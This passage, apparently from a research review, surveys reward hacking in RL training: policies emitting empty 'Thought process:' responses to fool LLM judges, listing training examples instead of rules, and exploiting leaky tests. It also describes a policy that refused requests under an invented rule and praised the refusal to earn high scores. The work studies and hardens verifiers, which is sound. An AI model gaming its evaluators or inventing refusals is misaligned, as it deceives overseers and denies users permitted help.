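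These effects carry over between prompts only because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. When Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own parameters, the number of prompts sharing the wrong answer no longer mattered. In another test, they varied the number of prompts sharing the wrong answer and the false positive rate, each eightfold. The number of prompts explained 43% of the variation in the shift between wrong and correct answers, and the false positive rate explained 12%.

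The result also depends on the training settings. At the two highest learning rates with Adam, a common optimizer, even wrong answers that the verifier accepted on only one prompt became more common. A large language model also shares far more between prompts than this small model does, so the exact numbers are unlikely to transfer. The direction of the result is consistent with the coding runs described earlier, in which false positives from leaky test suites did not spread.

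Two repairs to a verifier can remove the same number of errors but have very different effects on the model's true accuracy. Li and colleagues compared such pairs and found differences of up to 38 points. They recommend first fixing the mistakes that the verifier accepts and the model repeats across prompts.

### What a trigger costs to produce

A policy may come across a trigger and still be unable to produce it reliably. In CHERRL, Qwen3-4B produced the favoured words, tone and self-praise in at least 95% of trials when asked, but the favoured format in only 66%. Once hacking began, the format bias spread slowly, while the other biases spread rapidly.

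Changing the bonus helped separate the difficulty of the pattern from the strength of the incentive. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. If a weak incentive had slowed the format's spread, a bonus more than three times as large should have sped it up. The word bias on HealthBench took only 18 to 29 steps to go from 20% to 60%. But CHERRL includes only one hard-to-produce pattern, and the policy exploited it on only one dataset, so some other property of that pattern could also explain the delay.

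How much a trigger's difficulty matters depends on how much reward the policy can earn by solving the problem. A trigger that the policy produces in only 66% of its attempts is equivalent to one that it always produces but the verifier rewards 66% of the time. Attempting either one earns more than trying to solve the problem only while real solutions succeed less than 66% of the time.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed both effects in coding tasks that the models could also pass illegitimately. Two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, tried hacking from the first steps, but most attempts failed and they went back to solving the problems. After about 25 steps they returned to hacking, this time successfully. Limiting how many correct solutions could contribute to each update made the models return to hacking sooner. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving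 them, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still turned to hacking.

In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, policies exploited a pattern in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones. Real attempts at hard problems usually fail, so an exploit gains more reward relative to them. GRPO's normalisation also contributes to the difference, because it reinforces an exploit more strongly when fewer other answers in the group are accepted. If a group of eight contains one correct answer and one accepted exploit, the exploit has an advantage of +1.73. If it contains six correct answers and one accepted exploit, the advantage is only +0.38.

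### Early, mild exploits and late, damaging ones

The triggers a policy finds first are often not the most harmful. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, phrases that accompanied correct answers could spread from a low frequency but usually led only to a plateau, while phrases that accompanied wrong answers led to collapse if they were already common.

The CHERRL results show a similar trade-off. Self-praise had the lowest odds ratio on both datasets and took off last, yet it caused the largest loss on both. Scores fell from 31.7 before training to 23.7 after it on IFBench, and from 42.8 to 36.1 on HealthBench. Because self-praise took off last, it had less time to do damage, so longer exposure is unlikely to explain the larger loss.

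In the arithmetic experiments, rare triggers that conflicted with success faded away, whereas self-praise in CHERRL eventually took over, probably because the rewards take different forms. In the arithmetic task, a trigger never earned more than a correct answer, so it lost its advantage as the policy improved. CHERRL adds its bonus to the clean score, so even an excellent response earns 0.5 more if it includes self-praise. This incentive remains however good the policy becomes, which gives a slow-starting bias time to spread.

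The starting frequency at which a trigger becomes damaging also varies with the task. The patterns Lyu and colleagues studied replaced the solution entirely, so they conflicted with success as much as a trigger can. Some still took over from an exposure of about 1% of rollouts, well below the 5% minimum frequency in the arithmetic experiments. Real attempts quickly became competitive in the arithmetic task, whereas progress is probably slower on hard mathematics problems. Many of the patterns were also short, fixed strings, which are easier to reinforce than a habit spread over a long response.

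A short trial run can miss exploits that the policy discovers late. A 100-step trial in CHERRL would have revealed the tone and word biases on HealthBench but neither case of self-praise, since both appeared after step 450. Blocking the first exploit may also lead the policy to another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern blocked, and in each run the policy exploited a different pattern instead. Exposure correctly predicted the replacement in three of the four.

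### Do more capable policies exploit more?

Greater capability makes difficult triggers easier to produce, but it also raises the expected reward for real attempts. Gupta and Joshi point out that a policy too weak to produce a trigger cannot exploit it. Suppose a weak policy produces a trigger in 10% of attempts and solves 20% of the problems. It gets more reward by trying to solve them. A stronger policy that produces the trigger 90% of the time and solves 50% of the problems gets more reward by exploiting the verifier. A still stronger policy that solves 95% would gain little from the trigger.

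Some studies find more exploitation in larger models, but size alone doesn't determine which models hack. In the environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), hacking appeared only in models above a certain size in which direct probing detected knowledge of what the evaluator would accept and how to exploit it. Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, OLMo and Llama 3 families all reached hacking rates of 45% to 50%. In *Countdown-Code*, by contrast, Llama-3.1-8B resisted an exploit that Qwen models of similar size adopted, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B adopted it when the share of hacked examples was high enough.

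Other studies find the opposite trend. *SpecBench* (2026) measured the gap between coding agents' scores on visible and held-out tests in long programming tasks. Strong and weak models both scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the stronger ones had smaller gaps because their programs met more of the specification. Even the strongest had a gap. These results are weaker evidence about training because they compare finished models and because an incomplete program can also produce a gap. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports that models bluff less when they are better at producing certificates, the checkable evidence that its task rewards. It contrasts this with earlier work by Pan and colleagues, in which more capable policies exploited a misspecified reward more.

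Further reinforcement learning may affect exploitation more than model size does. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, the same model after further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence about one model family and does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models. Gupta and Joshi also report, citing *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), that models used shortcuts in a logic task more with greater reasoning effort and with longer reinforcement learning.

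The choice of training problems could reconcile some of these findings. On a fixed set of problems, a more capable policy solves more of them, so a trigger adds less reward. But problems that the policy always solves produce no update, so developers have a reason to replace them with harder ones as models improve. The success rate of real attempts then stays moderate while triggers become easier to produce, which would make exploitation more attractive for stronger policies. Researchers could test this directly by training policies of different strengths against the same verifier flaw, with problems chosen so that every policy has the same success rate.

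## Do rule checkers and unit tests have exploitable errors?

Some rule checkers and unit tests have exploitable errors, but a policy cannot widely exploit most of the errors researchers have measured. Answer checkers mainly reject correct answers in unfamiliar formats, and a missing unit test usually lets wrong programs pass on only one task. The damaging errors occur when a rule applies to every prompt and checks less than the task requires.

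### Answer checkers and harmless rewriting

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the answer key. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four checkers by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical value, such as adding a space or a full stop. Every rejection is therefore a false negative, and nobody has to judge whether the rewritten answer is equivalent to the original.

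| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Rewrites that got a verdict | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| String comparison, from the DeepSeekMath project | 95.2% | 100% | Spaces and punctuation (50%) |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% | Unreduced forms, such as 12/36 for 1/3 (52%) |
| Math-Verify, default setting for LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
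| Math-Verify, setting for plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

Each rate covers only the kinds of rewriting within the checker's stated scope, so the four sets of inputs differ somewhat. The choice of setting still matters, since the two settings of Math-Verify, an open-source library, gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs. All of the cascade's errors came from answers it could not parse.

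A policy can avoid most of these rejections, for instance by leaving out the full stop. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar case, in which policies learned to box their answers because Math-Verify accepts that format.

Xin also tested wrong answers, including integers one away from the reference. Three of the checkers rejected all of these. The cascade rejected the 1,081 whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted the 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more, for an overall false-positive rate of 16.0%. The threshold is 10,000 because the cascade tolerates a relative difference of 0.01%, and 1 is 0.01% of 10,000.

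This error is clearly systematic, but it is hard to exploit. The policy has to come within 0.01% of the right answer, which usually means solving nearly the whole problem. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, 0.01% was the only tolerance at which near misses did not make Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct collapse. Counting problems might be an exception, since counting one item too many is a common mistake. But the checker rejects that mistake whenever the answer is below 10,000, so training would still discourage it on most datasets. Xin ran no training, so nobody has tested this prediction.

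Parsing faults could be more serious. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared several mathematics checkers before training and found that the one from the Qwen2.5 project could lose an exponent while parsing, so that a² became a. If a checker did this to both the response and the reference answer, it would accept a³ where the answer was a². This error would affect every prompt with an exponent in its answer, but a policy would gain little from it unless it often got only the exponent wrong.

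### When a whole group shares an error

GRPO can steer a policy away from a rejected format only if the rollouts in a group differ in format. If the checker rejects all eight correct answers for the same reason, GRPO makes no update. Xin's second study, *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, found a correlation of 0.53 between the checker's errors within a group, which suggests that this could be common. At that correlation, eight rollouts carry as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones (8/(1 + 7 × 0.53)).

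The correlation depends strongly on the form of the answer. It was about 0 for answers with units and 0.09 for answers with stray spaces at the end, but 0.47 for fractions, 0.66 for intervals and tuples, and 0.69 for square roots. The formatting errors that were most common in the audit of rewrites are therefore the least correlated. This may be because stray characters vary from one rollout to the next, while a square root answer causes the same parsing problem in all eight rollouts. If so, the policy could learn to avoid the common errors but not the rarer ones.

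However, problems with square roots or intervals in their answers may also be harder. The study calculated the correlations from the rule-based checkers' verdicts, without using the human labels it collected for 5,556 responses. It does not separate difficulty from answer form, so the pattern may partly reflect which problems are hard for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

In the same study, formatting had little effect on rewards for ordinary training prompts. The study scored the model's real rollouts with four rule-based checkers, ranging from exact string comparison to one that handles percentages, fractions and the order of sets. The average reward varied only from 24.7% to 26.3% across checkers. Replacing one checker with another changed the sign of at least one advantage in no more than 0.83% of groups. The model mostly wrote clean, boxed answers, so it seldom produced the variants on which checkers disagree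 in an audit.

### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang measured what wrong answer keys cost when the wrong answers are mistakes that the policy itself tends to make.

Suppose a policy solves a problem in 30% of its attempts and gives one particular wrong answer in another 40%. If the verifier flips 10% of its verdicts at random, the right answer earns 0.9 on average and the wrong one 0.1, so training still favours the right answer. If the answer key instead lists that wrong answer as correct, the right answer earns 0 and the wrong one earns 1 every time. The verifier accepts no correct answers and 57% of wrong ones, so J on this prompt is −0.57. If 10% of prompts had such keys and the rest had perfect ones, training would push the policy in the wrong direction on that 10%, and more training would not average this out. The average J would still be 0.84, which would make the verifier look good.

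The wrong keys came from the dataset Shao and colleagues used when they raised accuracy by rewarding only wrong answers. Zhu and Kang found that many of these answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem, then removed every supposedly wrong answer that Math-Verify or a GPT-5 judge matched to one of them. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. Shao and colleagues' run had therefore rewarded correct responses on at least about one problem in six.

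The cleaned dataset may still contain some correct answers. Zhu and Kang first checked 20 random items and found that eight were correct. If the true share were 16.4%, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct answers only about 1% of the time. However, a final manual check of 100 of the judge's decisions found no errors.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mixtures of correct and wrong keys. When 10% of the keys were wrong, average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with clean keys. The gap grew steadily to 9.8 points when all the keys were wrong, but even then the model did about as well as one rewarded for putting any answer in a box. The drop was no larger because, as with random rewards, much of this model's improvement does not depend on the verifier's verdicts.

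The policy cannot trigger these errors at will, because each wrong key applies to one prompt and nothing in the prompt reveals which keys are wrong. But the wrong keys match the policy's existing habits, and training can strengthen a habit on many prompts at once. Consistent with this, the average reward during training was 149% higher with wrong keys than with clean ones, because the policy already gave many of the rewarded answers. Its outputs also became less varied. With several attempts per problem, the trained model scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained one, which suggests that it had lost some correct but less common approaches.

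Random integers between 1 and 1,000 did more harm as answer keys than the model's own mistakes, even though they don't match errors the model tends to make. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model within two passes through the data. A likely reason is that such a key almost never matches a response, so the few updates come from coincidences. A match is much more likely when the 16 rollouts give 16 different answers than when they all give the same one, and the matching response then gets an advantage of +3.87. When all the answers are the same, a match leads to no update because all the rewards are equal. The updates would then come mostly from prompts on which the policy is guessing, and would reinforce the guesses.

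Zhu and Kang also tested whether five alternatives to GRPO, including DAPO, Dr. GRPO and the forward correction with the true noise rates, could compensate when half of the keys were wrong. All five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean keys, and none was consistently better than plain GRPO on the same noisy data. The forward correction uses only the verdict, so on a prompt with a wrong key it still pushes the policy towards the wrong answer.

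Persistent errors can do less harm than random ones at the same rate. If a verifier reverses half of its verdicts at random, J is zero and the policy can't learn anything from any prompt. If half of the answer keys are wrong instead, the verifier still judges the other half of the prompts perfectly, and what the policy learns from those can carry over to new problems.

Real mistakes by human annotators did similar harm. Zhu and Kang trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on their 600 database questions from BIRD, using either the original or the corrected keys. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the original keys than with the corrected ones. With the forward correction, models trained on the original keys were still 5.1 to 16.3 points behind. The larger models lost accuracy too, although they could easily have memorised wrong keys in ten passes through only 600 questions.

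### Leaky unit tests

Unit tests err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. Zhang ran a controlled comparison of how this affects training, and preregistered the design, the main criteria and the margin for a meaningful loss. The tasks came from MBPP, which has about three tests per task. MBPP+, an extension, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks for 400 steps. One set of runs used the original "leaky" tests as the reward and the other used the extra tests. Both sets used the same tasks, settings and five random seeds. To measure true ability, Zhang scored all the models with extra tests on 292 other tasks from MBPP and HumanEval.

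The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on the other tasks was only 0.20 points lower than with the extra tests. The 90% interval for this difference runs from a gain of 0.42 points to a loss of 0.74, well within the registered margin of 1.5. The share of accepted programs that failed the extra tests rose only slightly, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last.

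Two other small models gave similar results for where the errors occurred:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between leakiness before training and false positives during it | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra false positives among accepted programs on leaky tasks, in points | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| Share of these false positives that were genuinely wrong | 48% | 45% | 63% |

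The first row compares each task's false positives during training with a simple audit beforehand. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The audit identified where most of the false positives would occur. They were also concentrated in a few test suites. For the Qwen model, 18 of the 250 suites accounted for about half of them.

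The last row shows that the extra tests also have faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs and found that about half had failed the extra tests because of a defective test, an invalid input or a time limit. The estimated share of programs that were actually wrong fell from 69% to 48% as the rules for excluding such cases improved.

### Why the leaky tests' errors did not spread

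In 12% to 14% of groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so the update reinforced only programs that fail the extra tests. Even so, the share of accepted programs that were false positives did not grow over time.

The replicator equation predicts this, because a wrong program that passes and a correct one earn the same reward. Training could favor one over the other only if false positives shared a feature that correct programs lack. Errors confined to single tasks rarely create such a feature. For example, a program that mishandles negative numbers may pass the tests on one task but fail them on another, while a program that handles them correctly passes both.

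Other observations fit this account. The 55 genuinely wrong programs from the largest source of persistent errors were all different, so the policy had not settled on one text to repeat. Zhang also sampled the three models before training. On 9 of the 11 tasks examined, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among their false positives before training as after, so the tests had selected mistakes that the models were already making.

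Zhang checked whether exploitation needed more time by running new 800-step experiments with DeepSeek-Coder and Llama, using three seeds for each set of tests. The share of groups in which only false positives earned reward did not grow in either model. The DeepSeek-Coder experiment was sensitive enough to detect a rise of about 3.4 points over the run, but the Llama experiment would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

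These results cover only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short programs and one set of 250 training tasks. Training improved the Qwen model by only about two points on the 292 test tasks, so even a loss of 0.75 points, the upper limit that Zhang reports, would be about a third of that improvement. A model that learned more from the same tests might lose more accuracy. The Qwen model also improved less on test tasks whose original suites were leaky, so the damage may have been concentrated there, but DeepSeek-Coder showed the opposite pattern.

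Tests in larger coding environments also accept some incorrect patches. Gupta and Joshi report an audit by Rajan (2026), *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, in which an automated attacker searched for such patches. It succeeded on 28.5% of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, and on at least 25% of those from R2E-Gym, an environment for training coding agents. Repairing the tests automatically was unreliable, because 61.9% of the replacement tests that language models wrote wrongly rejected the reference patch.

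Rajan's figures show how many tasks have an exploitable error that a determined search can find, not how often a policy would find it during training. If each error is specific to one task, exploits should spread between tasks no more easily than in MBPP. But fixing real bugs is much harder than writing short functions, so honest attempts fail more often, and a wrong patch that passes competes with fewer correct ones. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies in such environments.

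All the tasks share the code that runs the tests, so a policy could exploit an error in that code on every task. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* gives the example of a verifier that accepts a program's printed output as evidence that it works. A policy could print whatever the verifier looks for without writing the function at all. The puzzle environment of Khalifa and colleagues and the coding tasks of Wu and Tang also had weaknesses shared across tasks, and in both, some policies learned to cheat in most of their responses.

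### A logic checker that accepted lists

A verifier can have the same weakness without any bug in its code. In the tasks of *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, a model receives descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and must find a rule that explains the labels. For example, if the eastbound train has a red car and the westbound one has a blue car, a suitable rule is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker applies the rule to the same trains and accepts it if it gives every train the correct label.

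The answer "train0 is eastbound" also produces the right labels, but it is not a rule, because it only repeats the examples from the prompt and could not classify a new train. The checker is deterministic and works as specified, but it accepts this answer because the specification covers only the labels.

The researchers trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open reasoning model, for about 500 steps each. One copy got its reward from the ordinary checker, and the other from a modified checker that first renames the trains and cars. A rule about red cars still works after train0 becomes t1, but an answer that names train0 no longer applies to anything.

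With the ordinary checker, the scores from the two checks rose together until about step 250. Then the score the policy was trained on kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off. By step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the modified checker, the gap stayed close to zero throughout.

Lists became more common during training and buggy programs did not, because one procedure produces a passing list on every task. The names and number of trains change, but the policy can always copy the eastbound trains from the prompt. Copying also works however complicated the hidden rule is, so on hard tasks it gets far more reward than a real attempt. A wrong program that passes an incomplete test suite has neither advantage, since it is usually a real attempt with a bug, and a correct program would have gotten the same reward.

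Finished models show how strong the incentive can be. On the hardest quarter of the tasks, GPT-5-nano found a real rule for 3% and used a list or a disguised list on 74%. GPT-5 found a real rule for 50% and used such a shortcut on one task out of 250. The released Olmo-3-7B solved almost none of these tasks but never used the shortcut, so a low success rate alone is not enough to produce it. The policy also has to discover the shortcut, which may be why the two scores took 250 steps to separate. Comparisons between finished models are weaker evidence than the training runs because OpenAI has not published full details of how it trained its models.

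The levelling off resembles the plateaus in the arithmetic experiments. Lists probably replaced failed attempts more often than successful ones, so the policy kept the ability it had gained.

The renaming check works because its designers knew that a real rule still holds when the trains are renamed, while a list of names does not. It may still accept some answers that merely memorise the examples. A policy could describe each eastbound train by its complete set of features, such as "a train with a short red car and a long blue one, or a train with …". This answer would be little use for classifying new trains. But renaming leaves colours and lengths unchanged, so both checks would accept it and the gap between them would remain at zero. Scoring the rules on trains that were not in the prompt would reveal the problem. The training comparison also has only one run per checker, with one model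 on one kind of task. The two runs differ greatly, but they don't show how reliably or how soon a policy finds the shortcut.

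## What happens when the verifier is a language model?

A judge model's false positives usually depend on features of the response that trigger the same error on any prompt. Policies can learn to produce these features, and some have ended up writing responses that contain almost nothing else.

Judges often accept more wrong answers than rule-based checkers do. Gupta and Joshi report that, on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, which accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

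A language model judge grades every task with the same instructions, whereas a unit test checks only one task. The judge can also react to surface signs of a good answer, such as orderly steps or a heading that announces a solution. Because the policy writes the text that the judge reads, it can produce these signs without solving the task.

In judges that answer only "Yes" or "No", the verdict comes down to one number, which Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, write as

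F = z(No) − z(Yes)

where z is the score that the judge gives each word before choosing one. The judge accepts the response if F is negative. Suppose a stock phrase lowers F by 3 on every problem. It then turns a rejection into an acceptance wherever F was between 0 and 3, whatever the problem is about. In three models, the phrases that fooled the judge did tend to shift its internal state in a common direction, though the researchers examined only phrases that had worked.

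Stronger models can also be harder to grade. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without an answer key, rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones.

### Responses with no content

Judges can accept wrong responses even when they are given the correct answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the correct answer and a response with no content, and asked whether the response matched the answer. The ten responses they tested included a blank space, a colon, "Solution" and "Thought process:". The table shows how often some of the judges accepted these responses across five benchmarks, and how well each judge agreed with people on ordinary responses. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

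| Judge | Accepted on average | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Developers fine-tuned the last three models to check answers. Qwen2.5-72B's judgments matched people's almost as well as GPT-4o's did, yet it accepted empty responses more than four times as often. A test on ordinary responses would not have revealed this problem, because ordinary responses contain an answer.

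Larger judges were not consistently safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters had a low FPR and good agreement, but the FPR rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average FPR for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B to 40.4%.

Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped much more in mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. The judge may be solving the problem itself and then comparing its own answer with the key. Li and colleagues recorded one case in which a judge stated the correct number itself and then approved a string of gibberish. But this cannot be the only cause, because removing the question lowered the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended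 questions.

### Training against a judge

Zhao and colleagues discovered the weakness when one of their training runs, which used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of the outputs became "Thought Process:".

This judge accepted "Thought process:" an average of 79% of the time across the five benchmarks. If the rate was similar in training, a policy would have had to solve about four problems in five before real attempts earned more reward. The judge accepted "Solution" slightly more often, 82% of the time, but it was not the response that took over. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a policy first exploits the pattern with the highest exposure, which depends on how often the policy already produces the pattern as well as how often the judge accepts it.

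Zhao and colleagues describe a single collapsed run. Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ten random seeds. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small policy, for 500 steps on MATH problems, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. Each run produced 8,000 responses, and the researchers counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong ones. Five of the ten MATH runs collapsed, as did three of ten on GSM8K.

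Empty responses made up 88% of the 13,190 false positives in these 20 runs, but a few runs produced most of the false positives. One GSM8K run had 5,629, or 43% of the total.

The speed of collapse is also less certain than Gupta and Joshi imply. They write that empty outputs took over within about 170 steps, but this figure comes from one MATH run that Li and colleagues chose as an illustration. The policy in that run wrote coherent solutions until step 149 and empty strings by step 170. The judge accepted only 200 empty or nearly empty responses in the whole run. If the policy wrote only such responses for the remaining 330 steps, it produced about 5,300 of them, and the judge accepted fewer than 4%. The policy may therefore have been stuck while earning little reward, since a group of responses that all receive the same verdict produces no update.

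A larger policy solved more of the problems and exploited the judge less. Three runs with Qwen2.5-7B had 96, 164 and 191 false positives, and 85% of accepted responses were correct.

### When a static test points to the wrong judge

Li and colleagues also measured how many problems each judge could be fooled on by at least one string from a large collection. Comparing these results with training shows how poorly the two can match:

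| Judge | MATH problems on which at least one string passed | Training runs that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 5 of 10 |
| Omni-Judge | 99.4% | None |
| General-Verifier | 0% | 5 of 5 |

Omni-Judge accepted strings that the small policy never wrote during training, and it rejected the policy's empty and incoherent responses. General-Verifier rejected every string in the collection, but when a response broke off before giving an answer, the verifier supplied one in its own reasoning and then approved the response. About half of all outputs in the General-Verifier runs were false positives.

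The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers tested the two specialised judges with strings that worked on other models. They also replaced the entire response with the string. When they instead added strings to the end of a wrong solution, the share of problems on which at least one string passed fell to 58.1% for Omni-Judge and 23.0% for Qwen3-30B.

Even the static figures depend on the set-up. Zhao and colleagues found that General-Verifier accepted a blank space as the answer to 66.8% of MATH problems. Li and colleagues tested the same judge on MATH with the same ten responses, and it accepted none of them. Different prompts or software settings might explain the gap, but either result alone would be misleading about the judge.

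### Hardening the judge

Zhao and colleagues made a judge harder to fool by training it to reject responses that only begin a solution. They generated 20,000 solutions, kept the first sentence of each, labelled them as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the combined data produced Master-RM-7B, which accepted 0.1% of the content-free responses. None of the ten responses used in this test appeared among the added examples.

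Most of the improvement came without those examples. Multi-sub RM, which has the same base model but learned only from the original 160,000 examples, had already reduced the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The extra sentences mattered more for the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. Gupta and Joshi note that all tests of this judge were offline, so they do not show whether a policy would find another weakness during training.

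Li and colleagues did train policies against a hardened judge. To make the judge, they fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers and half were responses the judge should reject, including known triggers and realistic wrong solutions. On MATH, the average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and the median fell from 168 to 40. No run reached the threshold for collapse on either dataset. The share of accepted responses that were correct rose from 52.5% to 87.9%.

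The policy's true accuracy improved less, from 15.4% to 19.0%. Two of the ten MATH runs with the hardened judge still ended with responses averaging fewer than 30 words, so unstable training of a very small model may have partly caused some of the original collapses.

Hardening also worked less well against new triggers. With strings held out from the original collection, at least one string passed on 98.3% of problems before hardening and 0.4% after. With 3,954 strings from a new search, at least one passed on 10.25% of problems after hardening, and this share ranged from 8.75% to 31% across four hardened judges. The small policy did not exploit these weaknesses in 500 steps, but a stronger policy or a longer run would have more chances to produce strings that pass.

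### Scoring the steps instead of the answer

A process reward model is a language model that scores each step of a solution. In principle, it can reject a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning, which an answer checker cannot do. But it still scores text, and a policy can learn to write steps that score highly even when the reasoning is faulty.

Gupta and Joshi summarise two studies that used such models as the reward. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), rewording a policy's responses removed 43% of the reward it had gained through training. Rewording should leave the logic unchanged, so much of the gain seems to have depended on style. But the rewording may also have introduced errors or produced text unfamiliar to the scoring model, so 43% is only a rough estimate of how much of the gain was false. One process reward model in that study withstood direct attacks, but a policy still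 learned to exploit it during training.

In *VeriGate* (2026), training a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on step scores alone lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 71.11% to 31.16%.

Combining step scores into a single reward can create another problem, even if each score is reasonable. One of the methods compared in *VeriGate* multiplies the scores. If every sound step scores 0.95, a sound solution with ten steps gets a reward of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, while one with three steps gets 0.86. The policy therefore has an incentive to leave out steps.

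*VeriGate* keeps an ordinary answer checker as the main reward and uses the step scores only when every rollout in a group fails, which leaves the checker with no signal. Gupta and Joshi report that this avoided the exploitation. The rule limits how often the policy can exploit the step scores, but it protects least on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer, so the step scores determine nearly all of the updates on that problem.

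### Judges that reason before scoring

A more accurate judge helps up to a point. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. But Huang and colleagues, whom they also cite, saw a policy exploit a judge that had been fine-tuned for verification.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on open-ended requests, which have no answer key. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the reference judge and had it score responses from 0 to 9. They then fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers trained three policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

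Every policy trained with a judge that scored immediately ended with high scores from that judge and low scores from the reference judge. Increasing the judge's size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters generally delayed the decline in reference scores but did not prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference scores kept rising, slowly at first and much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps.

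The researchers read more than 100 responses from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and found the same trick throughout. The policy refused the request, invented a rule that prohibited it, and added an assessment that praised the refusal. The reference judge kept giving high scores even after the researchers changed its instructions to warn against this pattern.

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as its judge. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a version trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses scored 86.2%. The policies based on the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

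Agreement with the reference judge did not predict these outcomes. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge that used a list of criteria and scored without reasoning first reached 89.7, and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 89.3. But only the reasoning judge trained policies that the reference judge scored highly.

The reasoning judges had an important advantage in being trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues left out this stage, the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement fell only from 85.9 to 85.1, but policies trained against it no longer did well with the reference judge. A judge trained on another's reasoning may also pick up its weaknesses, so that a policy learns to exploit both. The experiments do not test this explanation directly, and it would not account for the success against GPT-4.1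 unless GPT-4.1 shares some of those weaknesses.

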